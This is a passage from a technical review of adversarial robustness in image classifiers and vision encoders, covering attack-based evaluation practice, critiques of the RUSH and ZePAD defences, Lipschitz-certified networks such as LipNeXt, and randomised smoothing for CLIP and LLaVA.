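2. Train the later classifier, then attack the complete system by maximising the classification loss. The gradient must pass through every component, including any denoiser or vote over several models. If the model adds noise, the attacker should average the gradient over many noisy copies.
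3. Increase the number of steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. If it rises, something is wrong with the attack.
4. Run AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradients, and try perturbations made for other models. Count an image as robust only if it withstands all of them.
5. Raise the radius beyond the training radius. At an ℓ∞ radius of 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If measured accuracy stays well above that level, the attack is failing.

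RUSH kept 56.7% accuracy at a radius of 32/255 after 80 attack steps. Pang and colleagues did not report results at larger radii, where this last check would have been most informative.

Thorough tests are slow. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, report that AutoAttack took 5.4 hours to test one large classifier on 1,000 images with an H100 graphics processor. They propose a faster score that compares the spatial pattern of the input gradient with the edges in the image, using one gradient per image and no attack. The score ranked pairs of models in the same order as attack-based tests about 84% of the time. It could help someone choose which models to test first, but it does not establish that any of them is robust.

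### What the attacker knows

A "white-box" attacker does not always have full access to the defended system. The details of that access matter for ZePAD, a defence for public pre-trained encoders described in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026). ZePAD combines three classifiers. Two use public encoders that the defender fine-tuned on adversarial examples, and the third uses an encoder that the defender trained privately on clean images. The system averages their class probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident classifiers.

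The attacker knows one of the two public encoders in the main tests, and both in the tests that Lei and colleagues call white-box. The attack, AdvEncoder, builds perturbations from a public encoder without knowing the later task. This table gives average accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 10/255 for encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10.

| Later task | No defence | ZePAD, one encoder known | ZePAD, both known |
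|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 22.4% | 78.3% | 80.1% |
| STL-10 | 52.0% | 73.1% | 75.6% |
| Animals-10 | 54.2% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Traffic signs | 17.2% | 74.9% | 80.7% |
| 20 ImageNet classes | 33.2% | 62.5% | 52.4% |
| House numbers | 13.1% | 87.0% | 89.1% |

When the attacker knows the second encoder, accuracy is 10 points lower on the ImageNet classes but higher on four of the other tasks. The two columns average over different combinations of encoders, which could explain the increases. For one combination, accuracy on the ImageNet classes was only 30.8%.

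Neither test gives the attacker access to the complete system. A real white-box attacker could target the privately trained classifier, which has had no adversarial training. Lei and colleagues weight each classifier in proportion to m × e^(3(m − 0.5)), where m is its highest class probability. Suppose an attack makes the privately trained classifier 99% confident in a wrong class, while the other two remain 80% confident in the correct class. The privately trained classifier then gets 52% of the total weight. The combined probability is about 0.52 for the wrong class and 0.38 for the correct one, so the attack succeeds although two of the three classifiers are right. This calculation is not in the paper, and an attacker would have to find such a perturbation, but the published tests do not cover this case.

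Measured robustness also depends on the perturbation radius. The average accuracy of five encoders on CIFAR-10 under AdvEncoder fell from 79.5% at 10/255 to 70.2% at 12/255, 63.8% at 14/255 and 57.8% at 16/255.

### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

A certificate is a radius within which a proof rules out any change of prediction, whatever attack someone invents later. If a classifier's scores have a known ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L, the certificate for an input is:

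radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

The gap between two scores can shrink by at most L√2 per unit of change in the input, so it cannot reach zero within this radius. With L = 1 and scores of 0.6 and 0.2, the certified radius is 0.28. Computing it takes one pass through the network.

An example from Brau and colleagues illustrates why the Lipschitz constant matters as much as the score gap. For one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a score gap of 10.2, but an ℓ2 change of about 0.07 was enough to remove it. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certificate of about 0.24 for the same image.

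The usual way to get a known Lipschitz constant is to limit each layer's constant to 1, since the product of the layers' constants bounds the constant of the whole network. This bound can be very loose, as the earlier example of two layers that cancel out showed. Designers therefore use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, to keep the bound close to the network's actual constant.

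A training penalty can bring the weights close to orthogonal but does not enforce the limit exactly. One approach that does is to compute each layer's weights with a formula that can only produce matrices within the limit. Another is to start with orthogonal matrices and use an optimiser whose steps keep them orthogonal.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use the second approach and replace convolutions with shifts of the features between neighbouring positions, which preserve vector lengths. This allowed them to train networks with up to 2 billion parameters, whereas most earlier certified networks of this kind had at most 32 million.

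Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certificate covering the stated radius. All radii in this table are ℓ2.

| LipNeXt model | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 million parameters | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 512 million, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% | – |
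| ImageNet, 2 billion, trained for 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |
| ImageNet, 2 billion, trained for radius 1 | 41.0% | – | – | 22.4% |

The loss in accuracy is modest on CIFAR-10 but large on ImageNet, where the ordinary Swin transformer discussed earlier reached 84.2% on clean images. Training the largest model took the equivalent of 17.8 minutes per epoch on a machine with eight H100 processors. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, increasing the model's size from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%.

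These figures cannot be compared directly with robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. A CIFAR-10 perturbation of that size can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about four times the largest certified CIFAR-10 radius in the table. An ℓ2 certificate of 108/255 covers all ℓ∞ perturbations only up to a radius of about 2/255. For ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ2 certificate of 1 covers them only up to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.66/255.

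#### What this would mean for contrastive encoders

The certificate doesn't require labels during pre-training. Any linear classifier added to a contrastively trained encoder with a Lipschitz constant of 1 would have a certificate for each image equal to the distance from the image's representation to the decision boundary. The classifier would have to use the encoder's raw vectors, because scaling short vectors to length one can increase the distances between them. Hu and colleagues trained their networks with labels and left training on image-text pairs to future work.

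Existing encoders such as CLIP are hard to convert because they usually use attention, which does not always have a finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed versions of attention that do, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

#### Errors in certificates

A certificate also depends on correct software. Brau and colleagues describe exploitable errors that a formal check revealed in one published certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although attacks produced many adversarial examples within that radius.

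Power iteration can also cause error because it approaches the spectral norm from below. Stopping early underestimates the Lipschitz constant and so overstates the certified radius. In the earlier example, where the true norm was 2 and one iteration found 1.08, the certified radius would be 1.85 times as large as it should be. A method that approaches the norm from above avoids this problem.

### Randomised smoothing

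Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for almost any existing classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot change the vote by much. The certified ℓ2 radius is:

radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If σ is 0.5 and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Brau and colleagues explain that this is also a Lipschitz certificate. After conversion by Φ⁻¹, each smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however unstable the original classifier is.

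The program must estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the radius guaranteed with 99.9% confidence is only about 3.2σ.

RUSH's reported robustness is far from a guarantee. Its noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17, and covering an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, or about ten standard deviations. With Gaussian noise of the same strength, a guarantee at that radius would require that fewer than one noisy copy in 10²³ get a different answer. RUSH uses uniform noise and 64 copies, and the paper reports no certified radii.

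Contrastive learning can help reduce the computation that smoothing requires. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) trains a network to give matching representations to the same image at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tunes it as a classifier. The classifier needs no separate denoiser at test time. Compared with smoothing methods that first clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, it raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by 5.3 points on average and reduced the computation needed for inference by a factor of about 85.

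#### Smoothing the representation

Xia and colleagues apply smoothing to the encoder itself, which gives the nearest thing to a guaranteed version of the cosine consistency loss. Their smoothed encoder returns the average of the unit-length representations of many noisy copies. Let c be the average cosine between these representations and the clean one, and let S = (1 + c)/2. For any perturbation of ℓ2 length up to ε, Xia and colleagues prove that

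cosine(attacked, clean) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

where the attacked representation comes from the smoothed encoder and the clean one from the original. If c is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, the cosine is at least 0.75 at a radius of 0.25 and at least 0.48 at a radius of 0.5.

Ordinary encoders respond too strongly to noise for this bound to be useful. With σ at 0.5, the average radius within which CLIP's cosine similarity stayed above 0.5 was only 0.10. Xia and colleagues therefore added a denoiser before the frozen encoder and a small correction network after it, and the average rose to 0.46.

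A bound on the cosine protects a prediction only if it satisfies the earlier margin condition. The zero-shot CLIP image in that example needs a cosine of at least 0.997. Even at a radius of zero, the bound reaches that level only if random noise barely changes the representation. Certificates are therefore much weaker for tasks with close alternatives, as the results for CLIP show.

| Task | Noise σ | Clean accuracy without smoothing | Certified at 0 | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 |
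|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ImageNet classes, trained classifier | 0.5 | 95.9% | 86.7% | 79.0% | 72.6% |
| Finding the matching COCO caption, no further training | 0.25 | 56.1% | 45.2% | 10.8% | 9.3% |

For the ImageNet classes, smoothing the classifier's answers instead of its features gave almost the same result at a radius of 0.5, with 73.3% certified. At a radius of 1, smoothing the answers certified 53.0%, and smoothing the features certified 50.0%. These results can't be compared with LipNeXt's, which cover all 1,000 classes. Both kinds of smoothing used 10,000 noisy copies of each image, while LipNeXt needs a single pass.

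For vision-language models, Xia and colleagues reduced the number of copies to eight. They attacked LLaVA with perturbations that move an image's features towards those of a different image, at an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255. Under one such attack, 1% of captions still matched the clean caption with the original encoder, 44% with FARE and 63% with the smoothed original encoder. No certificate covers this result, because a perturbation of that size can have an ℓ2 length of about 24 in a 224-by-224 image, while the certified radii for CLIP's features are below 1.
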